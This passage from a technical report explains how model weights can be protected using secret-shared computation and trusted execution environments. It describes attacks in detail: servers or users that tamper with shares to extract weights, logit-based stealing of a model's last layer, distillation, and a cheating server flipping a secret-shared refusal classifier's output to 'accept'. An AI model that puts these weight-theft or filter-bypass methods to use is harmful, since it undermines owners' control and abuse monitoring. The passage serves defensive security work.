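The method depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Both servers have to delete their old shares, including backups, because an old pair reveals the secret just as a new pair does. An intruder who is inside Alder during the change sees the 50 and can update the stolen shares, so that break-in exposes Alder's shares for both periods. An intruder who never leaves can read the new shares directly. As part of each change, operators would have to reinstall the machines from a copy they know is clean.

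The servers can also pass the model on to new operators. Konring's doctoral thesis on protocols run by changing committees treats publicly verifiable re-sharing, which outsiders can check, as a key building block. For a model with 70 billion weights, though, each new server would have to receive at least 560 gigabytes of shares, which is manageable once a month but hardly for every query.

Re-sharing doesn't fix a leak at the dealer either, because anyone who has both the permanent mask and the opened masked weights already has the model.

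### Downtime and the veto

Requiring every server to take part makes theft harder but the service less reliable. If each of three servers works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, all three work at once 97.0 percent of the time (0.99³), and at least two work 99.97 percent of the time. A service that needs all three would be down for almost 11 days a year, compared with less than three hours for one that needs any two.

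The higher figure depends on the service being able to switch protocols when a server fails. Any two servers with replicated shares hold enough to continue, but the usual protocol needs all three for each multiplication. If Cedar fails, Alder and Birch have to switch to a two-server protocol with triples. In the earlier example, Alder held 200 and 100, and Birch held 100 and 219. Alder can add its two numbers to get 44 modulo 256, and Birch can keep just the 219. These are ordinary additive shares of 7, since 44 + 219 = 263, which is 7 modulo 256. If someone has already prepared the triples, the service stays up but runs more slowly.

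Separate organisations also take longer to repair a joint system. Geoghegan reports that the partners in the COVID-19 project had no common release process, deployment system or calendar. Faults were hard to locate because wrong intermediate results looked just like correct ones, as they must in a private system. A full test involved at least three organisations and two phones simulating an exposure to the virus.

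A server that refuses to take part stops the model for the same reason a broken one does. With three additive shares, Alder can make its refusal permanent by destroying its shares, unless the owner or a backup can replace them. This gives the partners real control over the model's use, but it also lets Alder demand money for staying online.

Alder has little information on which to base a refusal. It sees random numbers whether a user asks about a recipe or a nerve agent. It can count queries, check who is sending them and limit the number of tokens, so it can enforce a rule such as "no use at night" or "no more than 10,000 requests a day". It can't enforce a rule about what people ask unless the servers see the prompts, or run a second model on the shares that checks each prompt and reveals only whether it passed. The second model would lengthen an already long response time.

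OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* proposes that a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee control a model together, with each use requiring approval from two of them. It would enforce this rule with an enclave, which lets members approve uses without being able to copy the model. Replicated shares also let any two servers approve a use, but those two can rebuild the weights and never need the third again. To give every member a lasting veto using shares, the group has to use three-of-three sharing and accept downtime whenever a server is offline.

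### Making collusion costly

An owner that can't detect collusion can try to deter it. The usual argument is that servers caught colluding would damage their reputations. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) says that the partners running servers for its Firefox browser have staked their reputations on doing so faithfully, and would resist even if Mozilla asked them to cheat. Liu and colleagues similarly expect large cloud companies to lose more from evidence of misbehaviour than they could gain from the data. Both arguments depend on someone discovering the collusion. They also don't apply to an intruder, who has no reputation with the owner to lose, or to a company obeying a secret order.

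Collusion is also hard to prove under a contract. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises $100 for each server's share. The buyer supplies one program that disguises a share before the server hands it over, and another that rebuilds the secret from enough disguised shares. A struggling server operator checks the programs and concludes that no court could convict it. With Shamir's scheme the operator would be right, because the owner of the secret knows all the shares and could have fabricated the evidence.

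In the traceable scheme, the owner and each server create that server's share together, without the owner learning all of it. If the owner later gets hold of the buyer's programs and the disguised shares, a tracing procedure can identify a server that sold its share and produce evidence for a judge. The owner can't fabricate such evidence against an honest server. Tracing could work if the buyer was an undercover agent or the police seized the buyer's computer.

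The scheme suits stored secrets much better than running models. Goyal and colleagues extend it to servers that compute on the secret, but the guaranteed chance of catching collusion is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of operations. LLaMA-7B needs about 7 billion multiplications per token, so the guaranteed chance is practically zero, although the real chance could be higher. Goyal and colleagues also leave open the case in which the servers use their own MPC protocol to rebuild the secret.

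Later work makes tracing more practical but adds conditions. According to Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026), earlier schemes rely on a designated tracer who holds private keys and must also be trusted. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TSS-PV*, describe a conflict between tracing and letting anyone verify that a share is genuine. Tracers feed dummy shares to a seized program and watch how it reacts, but if anyone can verify shares, the program can detect the dummies and reject them.

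Dziembowski and colleagues address the secret MPC protocol. In their scheme, rebuilding the secret takes an enormous number of hash computations. One machine can do these quickly, but they assume that doing them inside MPC is infeasible. Some colluder therefore has to compute the hashes on its own machine, outside MPC, and at least one colluder ends up with proof that it can send to a judge. The judge can be a program on a blockchain that confiscates the cheaters' deposits. In *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, Chiang, David and colleagues pursue a related idea for parties who hold pieces of a decryption key.

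Snitching conflicts with the purpose of sharing weights. The servers need shares that are easy to compute on under MPC, and they can add those same shares together to rebuild the weights without computing hashes or leaving proof. Snitching could protect a backup used only in emergencies, but not the copy used to answer queries.

Whether deposits deter collusion may also depend on how much the colluders trust each other. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies protocols in which one colluder can report the others. Its protocol requires only a small deposit and works even if the colluders sign their own contract penalizing informers, backed by a deposit larger than the protocol's by a factor of roughly the number of servers needed to rebuild the secret. If those penalties are unlimited, no scheme works, even with anonymous reporting. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive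 Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) adds that if the members of a coalition never harm each other, payments can at best limit the coalition's size, and only for secrets that lose value as more people learn them.

Model weights only partly meet that last condition. A criminal who wants to sell a stolen model would prefer to have the only copy, but a state that wants to use one loses little if an ally has it too. A stolen model is also valuable enough to pay for the colluders' silence. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and colluders stealing a model that expensive could back their contract with far more money than a small deposit can counter. Dziembowski and colleagues acknowledge that if one attacker controls enough servers, nobody is left to inform on the collusion.

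Contracts and audits are more useful against failures with a common cause, which leave evidence. An auditor can check which cloud each operator uses, who has administrator rights and where the software comes from. A contract can forbid shared contractors and require notice before one operator buys another. These measures would not uncover a private agreement between two directors, but judging by the earlier numbers, common causes may be the larger part of the risk.

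### Who runs the second server

Separately run servers are already used in practice, mostly for statistics. In the COVID-19 system, each phone split its data into two shares and sent one to each of two organisations. The organisations computed totals for health authorities without seeing any individual's data. ISRG then built a general service called Divvi Up, which Mozilla uses to learn how people use Firefox. ISRG runs one server and Mozilla runs the other. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and Mozilla combines the two sums.

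Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, report that Divvi Up has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, at times over 450 million in a week. The servers are ordinary machines in commercial clouds. The hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server, and Jones and Geoghegan say this problem stopped most earlier projects. The protocol is still a draft standard (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*). Standardisation should eventually allow operators to run independently written programs, so that they don't share one program's flaws.

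Divvi Up shows that two organisations can keep such an arrangement going for years, but running a language model requires far more of the operators. Divvi Up is fast because it computes only a few things, such as sums, counts and histograms. Jones and Geoghegan consider general-purpose MPC far too resource-intensive even for their data. The second operator for a large model would need enough memory for a full set of shares and a very fast connection. Many of the organisations with such equipment are cloud providers or AI companies, which may have their own uses for the weights. The temptation to collude is also different, because the operators would get the entire model at once, whereas Divvi Up's would get browser statistics.

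Mozilla's arrangement suggests that an owner can avoid searching for two trustworthy outside operators by running one of the two servers itself and leaving the other to the partner. The owner has no reason to help steal its own model, so collusion is no longer a concern, and it can stop the service at any time. However, it would have to do about half of the computation for every query and keep its server close enough to the partner's for the protocol to run at a tolerable speed. This would not help an owner who wanted a partner mainly for its computing power.

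## Servers that cheat and users who probe

If the owner runs one server and the partner runs the other, they won't pool their shares, but the partner's server can still send wrong numbers. Most of the protocols described so far, including PUMA and FuseFSS, are proven secure only if the servers follow the instructions. A wrong number can spoil the answer, and the way the answer changes can reveal a weight.

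### One wrong number

In the earlier example, Alder and Birch multiplied the weight 7 by the input 5. They opened the masked weight e = 252 and the masked input d = 241, and Birch's part of d was 145. Suppose Birch sends 146 instead, so that both servers continue with d = 242. Alder's share of the product is now 138 and Birch's is 160. These add up to 298, which is 42 modulo 256. The correct product is 35, so the result is too large by 7, which is the secret weight.

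In the formula wx = c + eb + da + ed, raising d by 1 adds a + e to the result, which equals w because the servers defined e as w − a. Raising e by 1 instead adds the input x. Alder can't notice either change, because 146 looks as random as 145.

Birch doesn't see the 42, since the product stays in shares. But Birch's operator can open an ordinary user account, ask the same question twice and cheat only the second time. In a deep network, later layers distort the difference between the two answers, though attackers can work around this, as the user attacks described below show. A semi-honest protocol with a collusion threshold of one therefore may not stop a single malicious server with a user account from recovering weights.

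Even without an account, Birch can learn from whether a run fails. Suppose the value −40 is about to enter a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If Birch adds 30 to its share, the value becomes −10, the ReLU still returns zero, and the answer stays the same. A value of 40 would become 70 and disturb everything after it. So if a user complains or somebody stops the run, Birch learns that the value was above −30. Birch can narrow the value down by repeating this with other shifts, and use enough such values to form equations for the weights.

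### Tags that a cheater can't forge

The standard defence is a message authentication code (MAC), or tag, a number computed from a value and a secret key. Someone who changes the value without knowing the key can't produce the matching tag. In MPC the tag is the key times the value, and the servers hold the value, the key and the tag in shares, so neither server knows the key. The SPDZ family of protocols, which dates from 2012, works this way.

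The example below uses the prime 257 as its modulus. Birch adds 1 to its share when the servers open the weight, so they read 8 instead of 7.

| | Real value | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 200 | 64 |
| Key | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Tag (key × weight) | 210 | 100 | 110 |
| Check if they open 7: tag − 7 × key | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| Check if they open 8: tag − 8 × key | −30 | 4 | −34 |

Each server can compute its part of the check alone. If the two parts don't add up to zero, somebody has cheated and the servers stop. To pass the check, Birch would have to add 30 to its share of the tag, which means guessing the key. With this modulus it would succeed once in 257 attempts, and with a modulus near 2^64 about once in 18 quintillion.

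Birch also mustn't see Alder's 4 before sending its own part, or it could send −4 and make the sum zero. So each server first sends a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it. The servers can check thousands of opened values together by adding them up with random coefficients, but they must finish the check before they release the answer. After a failed check, Birch can work out the key from the −30, so the owner has to tag all the weights again under a new key.

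Values keep valid tags throughout the computation. Adding two values also adds their tags, and multiplication works if the numbers in the triple have tags too. A cheating server could still have spoiled the triple while helping to make it, so a common remedy is to "sacrifice" triples by using one to check another and then discarding the first.

With a modulus of 256, Birch could forge a tag half the time. If Birch adds 128 to a value, the tag should change by 128 times the key, which is 0 modulo 256 if the key is even and 128 if it is odd, so Birch only has to guess whether the key is even or odd. Protocols that use powers of two therefore add extra bits to the modulus for the check, so that a forger has to guess all of those bits.

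For a model with 70 billion weights, 64-bit tags raise each server's storage from 560 to 1,120 gigabytes, not counting the extra bits. The overhead is greater in preparation. *Muse* (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) compared Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol from the SPDZ family, with the semi-honest protocol Delphi on a small image-recognition network. Its figures imply that Overdrive took about 46 times as long to prepare and about 19 times as long online.

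### Three servers that check each other

Replicated sharing makes many checks easier, because two servers hold each share. In the earlier example, Birch and Cedar both held the share 219, and Alder did not. When the servers open the weight, Birch and Cedar can both send that share to Alder. If Birch sends 220 and Cedar sends 219, Alder knows that one of them cheated. This check works only against a single malicious server, but any two servers in this scheme can rebuild the weights anyway.

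Multiplication is harder to check because each server computes its own part of the nine terms, and no other server has all the numbers needed to repeat that work. The servers either check the products against prepared triples or use distributed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a server convince the others that its result is right without showing them its inputs.

*Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) lists the traffic for protocols of this type. Astra, a semi-honest protocol, sends three numbers per multiplication in total. SWIFT, which withstands one malicious server, sends six if it uses the proofs, but these require more computation. If SWIFT sacrifices triples instead, it sends three ordinary numbers and nine longer ones. When ordinary numbers have 64 bits and longer ones have 40 more, this is about six times Astra's traffic.

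For language models, the comparisons in the non-linear functions add the most overhead. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, reports that Privformer, a three-server system that withstands one malicious server, runs a basic transformer about five times slower than the semi-honest system Ditto. The paper's own system, also called Mosformer, uses function secret sharing with keys that the servers can verify, and runs each evaluation redundantly across the three servers. A comparison takes 18 rounds regardless of the numbers' bit length. Mosformer was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and Falcon, another system of this type.

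Cheng and colleagues also report that Mosformer's online phase was 1.2 to 9 times faster than those of several semi-honest systems, including PUMA and BumbleBee. The protection against cheating may still add running time, because the online figures leave out Mosformer's slow key generation, which happens in the preparation phase. Mosformer also switches to shorter numbers where it can, which reduced its running time by 30 percent and would help a semi-honest system too. The tests used BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than LLaMA-7B.

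Cheng and colleagues call protection against malicious parties an open problem for transformers when there are only two servers. However, *FuseFSS* cites SHARK, a 2025 system that uses function secret sharing against such parties.

### Stopping or finishing

Most of these checks only let the honest servers stop with an error, which is called security with abort. A malicious server can therefore shut down the service by deliberately failing a check. This is unavoidable with two servers, as Brüggemann and colleagues explain, but an honest majority can provide fairness, meaning that the honest parties get the output if the cheater does, or robustness, meaning that they always get the output regardless of how the cheater behaves.

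For valuable weights, stopping is usually the safer choice. A simple way to guarantee an answer is for the servers to identify one that must be honest and send it everything, so that it can finish the computation alone. That server would then hold a readable copy of the model. An owner who wants guaranteed output needs a protocol that avoids this step.

Stopping after a failed check isn't enough if the service restarts automatically, because a cheating server can then keep trying. With two servers, Alder can detect that Birch cheated, but the owner can't tell which one did because each accuses the other. With replicated shares, Alder can't tell from a mismatch between Birch and Cedar which of them cheated. Operators should therefore treat a failed check as a possible break-in and examine all the machines before restarting.

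### Testing the answers

Tags and redundancy show that the servers computed correctly on the weights they were given, but not that these were the right weights. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, considers a provider that advertises a good model and runs a worse one. The user prepares a batch that contains several copies of each real question, adds public test questions with known answers, and shuffles everything. The provider can't tell the items apart, because it never sees them in readable form. If too many test answers are wrong, or copies of the same question get different answers, the user rejects the whole batch.

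For example, a batch might contain one real question in three copies and three test questions. To falsify the answer without being caught, the provider has to pick exactly the three copies from the six items. There are 20 ways to pick three items from six, so its chance is 1 in 20. With R questions, B copies of each and T test questions, where T is at least B, the chance is at most

R / C(RB + T, B),

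where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 512 questions, five copies of each and 100 tests, this is less than one in a trillion. The user pays for 2,660 runs to get 512 answers, or about 5.2 runs per answer. A batch of eight questions needs 20.5 runs per answer, because the tests are spread over fewer questions and each question needs eight copies.

On a small speech-recognition network, Fusion processed 1,845 samples in 43 seconds, whereas LevioSA, which enforces correct behaviour cryptographically, took 35 minutes. Dong and colleagues compared Fusion with the semi-honest protocol CrypTFlow2 on ResNet50, in batches of 512. Fusion took 8.7 minutes per question over a wide-area network, compared with 10.2 for CrypTFlow2. Over a local network, Fusion took 5.2 minutes and CrypTFlow2 took 4.0, although the paper's introduction describes Fusion as faster there too. Neither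 comparison isolates the overhead of the tests, because Fusion ran on top of Cheetah, a more efficient protocol than CrypTFlow2. Cheetah without the tests would need about a fifth as many runs.

This method assumes that the user is honest and protects them from a bad provider, but it does little to protect the weights. The user discovers a wrong answer only after receiving it, and a user who secretly operates the cheating server then already has the answer they cheated to get. The method is also awkward for language models. Truncation on shares rounds at random, which can change a close choice between two tokens, so two copies of the same prompt may continue differently even when nobody has cheated.

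A wrong output can also reveal the weights directly. *SONNI*, by Sperling and Kulkarni, describes such an attack on homomorphic encryption. The owner and the user each encrypt their data under their own key, a hired server computes on both, and the owner helps decrypt the result for the user. A malicious server can return the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted answer. The owner can't tell the difference, so it helps decrypt its own model for a user who is colluding with the server. To prevent this, the owner in SONNI hides random test values among the inputs and helps decrypt only if the results for these are correct. With secret-shared weights, one honest server prevents this swap, because it releases only its share of the value the protocol designates as the output.

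Checking the computation takes far less work than hiding it. *Maverick* (2026) lets a user hand a model's linear operations to an untrusted server and verify the results. With verification alone, a laptop could use a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights at 7 to 15 tokens per second. This doesn't help an owner with secret weights, because the model is publicly available, but the speed suggests that most of the slowdown in MPC comes from secrecy.

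### A user who takes part in the computation

In many two-party protocols, such as BumbleBee, the parties are the user's own computer and a provider that can read the weights. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the user is the party to worry about, since a provider has many users, who have various motives and can easily stay anonymous. They showed that a cheating user can steal the weights from a group of semi-honest protocols, including Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and SecureML.

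The attack cancels the effect of the non-linear functions. Suppose −4 is about to enter a ReLU. The user adds 100 to their own share, so the value becomes 96, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The user then subtracts 100 from their share of the result, which restores −4. If the user does this at every ReLU, the network behaves as if it had only linear layers, and the user can solve for its weights with ordinary algebra.

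This attack needed 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used only queries and answers (the abstract of *Muse* gives the lower figure as 22). It recovered the weights exactly, and the number of queries grew with the number of weights in the network, not its depth. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on networks up to 100 times deeper than any the earlier attack had worked on.

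The attack relies on the scores that the model gives to every answer, but *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) showed that a provider can't prevent theft by returning only the winning answer. The user first finds an input for which two answers tie, so that the slightest change tips the result. They then shift a value just before it enters a ReLU, as Birch did earlier. If the value is −4, a shift of 3 changes nothing, but a shift of 5 breaks the tie. The user repeatedly halves the range between two such shifts until they find the value, then works out the weights from many such values.

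On the image network ResNet-18, Chen and Fan needed fewer than 50 queries to recover each weight, with an average error of less than 0.03 percent. The network has about 11.7 million weights, so copying all of them could take up to 585 million queries. At one query per second, that many would take more than 18 years. An attacker would have to run many queries in parallel or copy only a few layers.

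An ordinary user can't recover the exact weights, however many questions they ask, because changes to neighbouring layers can cancel out, as in the volunteer network of Long and colleagues. Different weights can therefore give the same answers. A user who can shift the values between the layers can tell these weights apart.

Muse, a system by Srinivasan and colleagues, stops this by attaching tags to the user's shares so that the provider notices any shift. The user also gets the labels for a garbled circuit only if their input matches the tagged values. Muse took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi in both phases and exchanged 20 times as much data during preparation.

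Later systems reduced this overhead. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) reports that SIMC (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) improved on Muse by a factor of at least 4 in computation and more than 28 in communication. CRISP replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which cuts communication by up to 94 percent and response time by up to 43 percent compared with SIMC. SOCIUM, one of the protocols by Brüggemann and colleagues, adds a semi-honest helper server, which helps it send 14 to 60 times less data than SIMC.

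Optimising such a defence can also break it. Fang and colleagues found that combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits might let users learn the values going into and out of each ReLU. These values include the inputs and outputs of the linear layers in between, so a user could recover the weights by linear regression. In their test on one layer of a small network, the recovered weights were almost exact.

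An owner whose model runs on separate servers can avoid these attacks by keeping users out of the computation, so that they only send shares of the prompt and receive shares of the answer. The servers still have to check the input. A secret token should arrive as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, but a dishonest user could enter 0.5 in two places, or 1,000 in one, to test the model on inputs that no real prompt produces. The servers can prevent this by using the shares to check that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. This takes 32,000 multiplications, compared with 131 million for looking up the token. There is no such simple check if users compute the starting vector themselves, as in SecureRouter.

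### A user who only asks questions

MPC computes the agreed function correctly, so the user gets the same information from the answers as with an ordinary service.

The last layer is the most exposed. In LLaMA-7B it turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 lists. If a user sees all the scores, then after about 4,100 varied answers, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The user then knows the model's width and the last weight matrix, except for an unknown transformation of the matrix's 4,096 inputs.

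Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The services returned only a few scores at a time, so the researchers reconstructed the rest using an option that lets customers make chosen tokens more likely. For under $20, they recovered the last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. In a model like LLaMA-7B, this matrix holds about 2 percent of the weights, and the method doesn't recover the layers below it.

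Recovering a whole network from its answers takes far more queries. In their 2022 comparison of attacks, Chen and Fan list about 200 queries per weight for the strongest method that solves for the weights, which had worked only on networks of up to four layers. At that rate, recovering a model with 7 billion weights would take 1.4 trillion queries, even if the method worked on deeper networks.

Distillation is the more practical threat. The attacker collects answers and trains another model to imitate them. This doesn't recover any weights, but it can transfer much of what makes them valuable. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own model, R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared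 with 79.8 percent for R1. But DeepSeek could read R1's complete reasoning, discard bad answers and ask as many questions as it liked, which a thief might not be able to do.

MPC's slowness is currently a considerable obstacle to distillation. FuseFSS takes 8.9 seconds for one pass of LLaMA-7B. At one pass per token, one pair of servers would need about 225 years to give an attacker 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Any progress that makes MPC usable for ordinary customers will also shorten this time.

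The owner can limit what each answer reveals. If the servers choose the next token while the scores are still secret-shared and send only that token, the user doesn't receive the scores needed for the attack on the last layer, but can still use the text for distillation. The owner can also distort the model slightly. Dong and colleagues tested an existing defence that perturbs a classifier's activations, which changes its output probabilities. It reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 42.7 percent, while lowering the model's own accuracy by 1.75 percent and adding less than 1 percent to the running time. A language model can tolerate less distortion, because customers read its answers and would notice if they got worse.

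### Monitoring queries that nobody can read

Servers that receive prompts only as shares can't look for systematic questioning that suggests distillation, or for requests for help with a weapon. *FuseFSS* warns in its impact statement that more efficient private inference could complicate monitoring and abuse prevention.

This conflict arises when users want to keep their prompts from the servers, as a hospital or a law firm might. An owner who only wants to protect the model can avoid it by letting the servers read and filter the prompts while the weights and activations stay in shares.

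FuseFSS suggests authenticated access, rate limits and auditing the output when an authorised endpoint reveals it. Limiting tokens per customer restricts how much training data one customer can collect for distillation. An attacker can get around this limit by opening many accounts, so it depends on good identity checks. Rate limits also do little against misuse that needs only one answer.

Auditing the output means someone other than the user reads the answers. The prompt technically stays hidden, but an answer about treating a rare disease reveals much of what the patient asked. If the answers can be read only on users' own computers, the provider cannot audit them.

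The remaining option, checking each prompt with a classifier that runs on shares, needn't add much to the response time. FuseFSS estimates that BERT-base, a small model that developers often adapt for classification, takes 3.4 seconds to process 128 tokens over a local network. The classifier has to run only once per prompt, and perhaps once more on the answer, while the main model runs for every token. At FuseFSS's speed for LLaMA-7B, a 500-token answer takes more than an hour.

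Such a check also needs protection against malicious servers. If 1 means "refuse" and 0 means "accept", a cheating server can turn a refusal into an acceptance by subtracting 1 from its share of the result. Tags would prevent this, but they would have to cover the entire classifier.

A filter that runs on secret-shared prompts would also be harder to maintain than an ordinary one. Nobody could read a refused prompt to check whether the refusal was a mistake, or collect examples of new tricks to improve the classifier. A customer trying to distill the model may ask only harmless questions, so to detect this the servers would have to compare many of that customer's prompts while the prompts stay secret-shared.

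Users also have reason to be wary, because whoever chooses the classifier learns one bit about every prompt. That bit could just as well indicate whether the user mentioned a strike or a political party. Users who want private prompts would need to know which classifier the servers run, but publishing it would help attackers find prompts that get past it.

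## How a trusted execution environment runs a whole model

A trusted execution environment (TEE), unlike an MPC server, holds the whole model in readable form. Its processor multiplies ordinary numbers, so it can run the model without triples, approximated functions or a second server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic base their design for such a system on the premise that inference needs full access to the weights. A machine that runs a model alone does need it, but MPC systems such as PUMA run models without giving any server full access. These systems are too slow to weaken the practical case for TEEs. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues call TEEs the only pragmatic way to protect language models. Tags like those of the SPDZ protocols detect a server that sends false numbers, so they are wrong to add that MPC can't address attacks on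 a computation's integrity.

### From the owner's disk to the processor

Suppose an owner wants Alder to host a model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the weights reach Alder's processor as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key service. Alder can keep the encrypted files in ordinary storage.
2. Alder starts the enclave, which contains a program for loading and running models. The hardware computes a measurement of this program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes.
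3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. It sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation, which contains the measurement and the public key, signed by the hardware.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the owner approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
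5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU.

Alder carries all of these messages, because the enclave's only connection to the outside is a tunnel to programs that Alder runs. Alder can copy the key service's reply but can't decrypt it, since the private key never leaves the enclave.

The program itself is not secret. It treats the model as data, so the owner can use one program for many models. It must not contain passwords or keys, because Alder could extract them from the file.

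### Keeping the operating system out

The processor encrypts a TEE's memory and blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from reading it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that contain a complete virtual computer. The processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary key. A circuit on the chip encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so someone who copies the memory chips' contents gets encrypted data.

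Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, states that inference in a TEE operates on unencrypted weights. Encryption protects the weights only on the way to and from memory. They are readable inside the processor, so a flaw in its isolation can expose the model.

The main designs differ in how much software they place inside the boundary. Intel's SGX protects a single process. According to Chrapek and colleagues, developers often run that process on a small substitute for an operating system, such as Gramine, which handles the enclave's requests to the host and encrypts its files. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including an ordinary Linux system. Existing AI software runs there with little change, but the owner has to trust far more code and set up disk encryption separately.

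An owner of a large model has little choice between the two, because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with a confidential virtual machine. Anyone who needs these GPUs therefore also has to trust a full operating system.

### The chain of signatures

The key service must verify that a genuine chip signed the attestation, not a program imitating one. Gu and colleagues describe how the signature can be traced back to NVIDIA for its H100 GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines its secret key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation. The burned-in key signs a certificate for the second key, and NVIDIA vouches for the burned-in key through further certificates. The chain of five certificates ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because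 a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The verifier then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the certificates have been revoked. It downloads the expected measurements for this version of the firmware and driver from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the measurements in the GPU's report, which can hold up to 64. A match shows that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA published, but that firmware may still have flaws.

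The CPU has a separate chain that ends at Intel or AMD. Both chains matter because the GPU's verifier can run inside the virtual machine, and only the CPU's attestation shows that nobody has altered the verifier there. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that checks the evidence from both chips, as its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

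Amazon's Nitro Enclaves get their attestation from Amazon's hypervisor, so an owner who wants to hide weights from Amazon would have to rely on Amazon's signature.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, which may already support rules that release a key only to a particular enclave. But the provider could bypass those rules, and an intruder in the owner's account could rewrite them.

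The owner can instead run the service on its own machine, perhaps in another cloud. The host then no longer controls the rules, but the owner must protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could release the key to a fake enclave.

The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE that runs the model, which generates the key and never releases it. RAND's upper security levels effectively require this option. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the enclave may have to run continuously to keep the key in memory. The owner also could no longer stop Alder by refusing the next key request, unless the enclave's program requires the owner's approval. For a model on a partner's premises, a key service on the owner's machine gives the owner more control.

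The model's owner has to keep the list of approved programs up to date. Suppose someone discovers a flaw in last year's enclave program. If that program's measurement is still on the list, Alder could start the program, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights, so the owner has to remove the measurement. The owner must also never approve enclaves in debug mode, which lets the host inspect their memory.

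### Checking the program

A measurement identifies a program without showing what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the parties be able to read its source code. The parties also need to know that the running program was compiled from that source, since whoever compiles it could add a function that sends out the weights.

The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. If Alder compiles the program, the owner can compile it again elsewhere and compare the measurements. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave. If this isn't possible, the parties can analyse the finished program and compare it with the source, or use a program that an independent group has built and checked.

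An owner who cares only about the weights could compile the program on its own machine and skip this comparison, but an intruder on that machine could then tamper with the program unnoticed. A second build on an unrelated machine would reveal the change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk about enclave-building tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with sufficient access to the network could have replaced the tools.

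Linux, Python and PyTorch run in the enclave alongside the owner's code, so reading that code checks only part of the software. A flaw in any of the three can also expose the model. The white paper advises starting with an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A GPU is a separate device, and the host can observe or alter the data that travels between it and the CPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper chips, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret at startup and derive encryption keys from it. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Data returns to the virtual machine by the reverse route.

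The H100 keeps the weights unencrypted in its memory and uses a firewall to block the host's access. To test how much of the GPU's control interface the host could still see, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of it, four bytes at a time. Without confidential mode, about 333,000 of the 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what the registers that remain readable do, and much of the firmware is also closed. Gu and colleagues also found that the commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, but some of the accompanying information was not.

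Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the GPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that it does, though they couldn't test it. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that a firewall protects the memory without encryption, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who examined only an H100. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically probe the memory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package.

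### Links between GPUs

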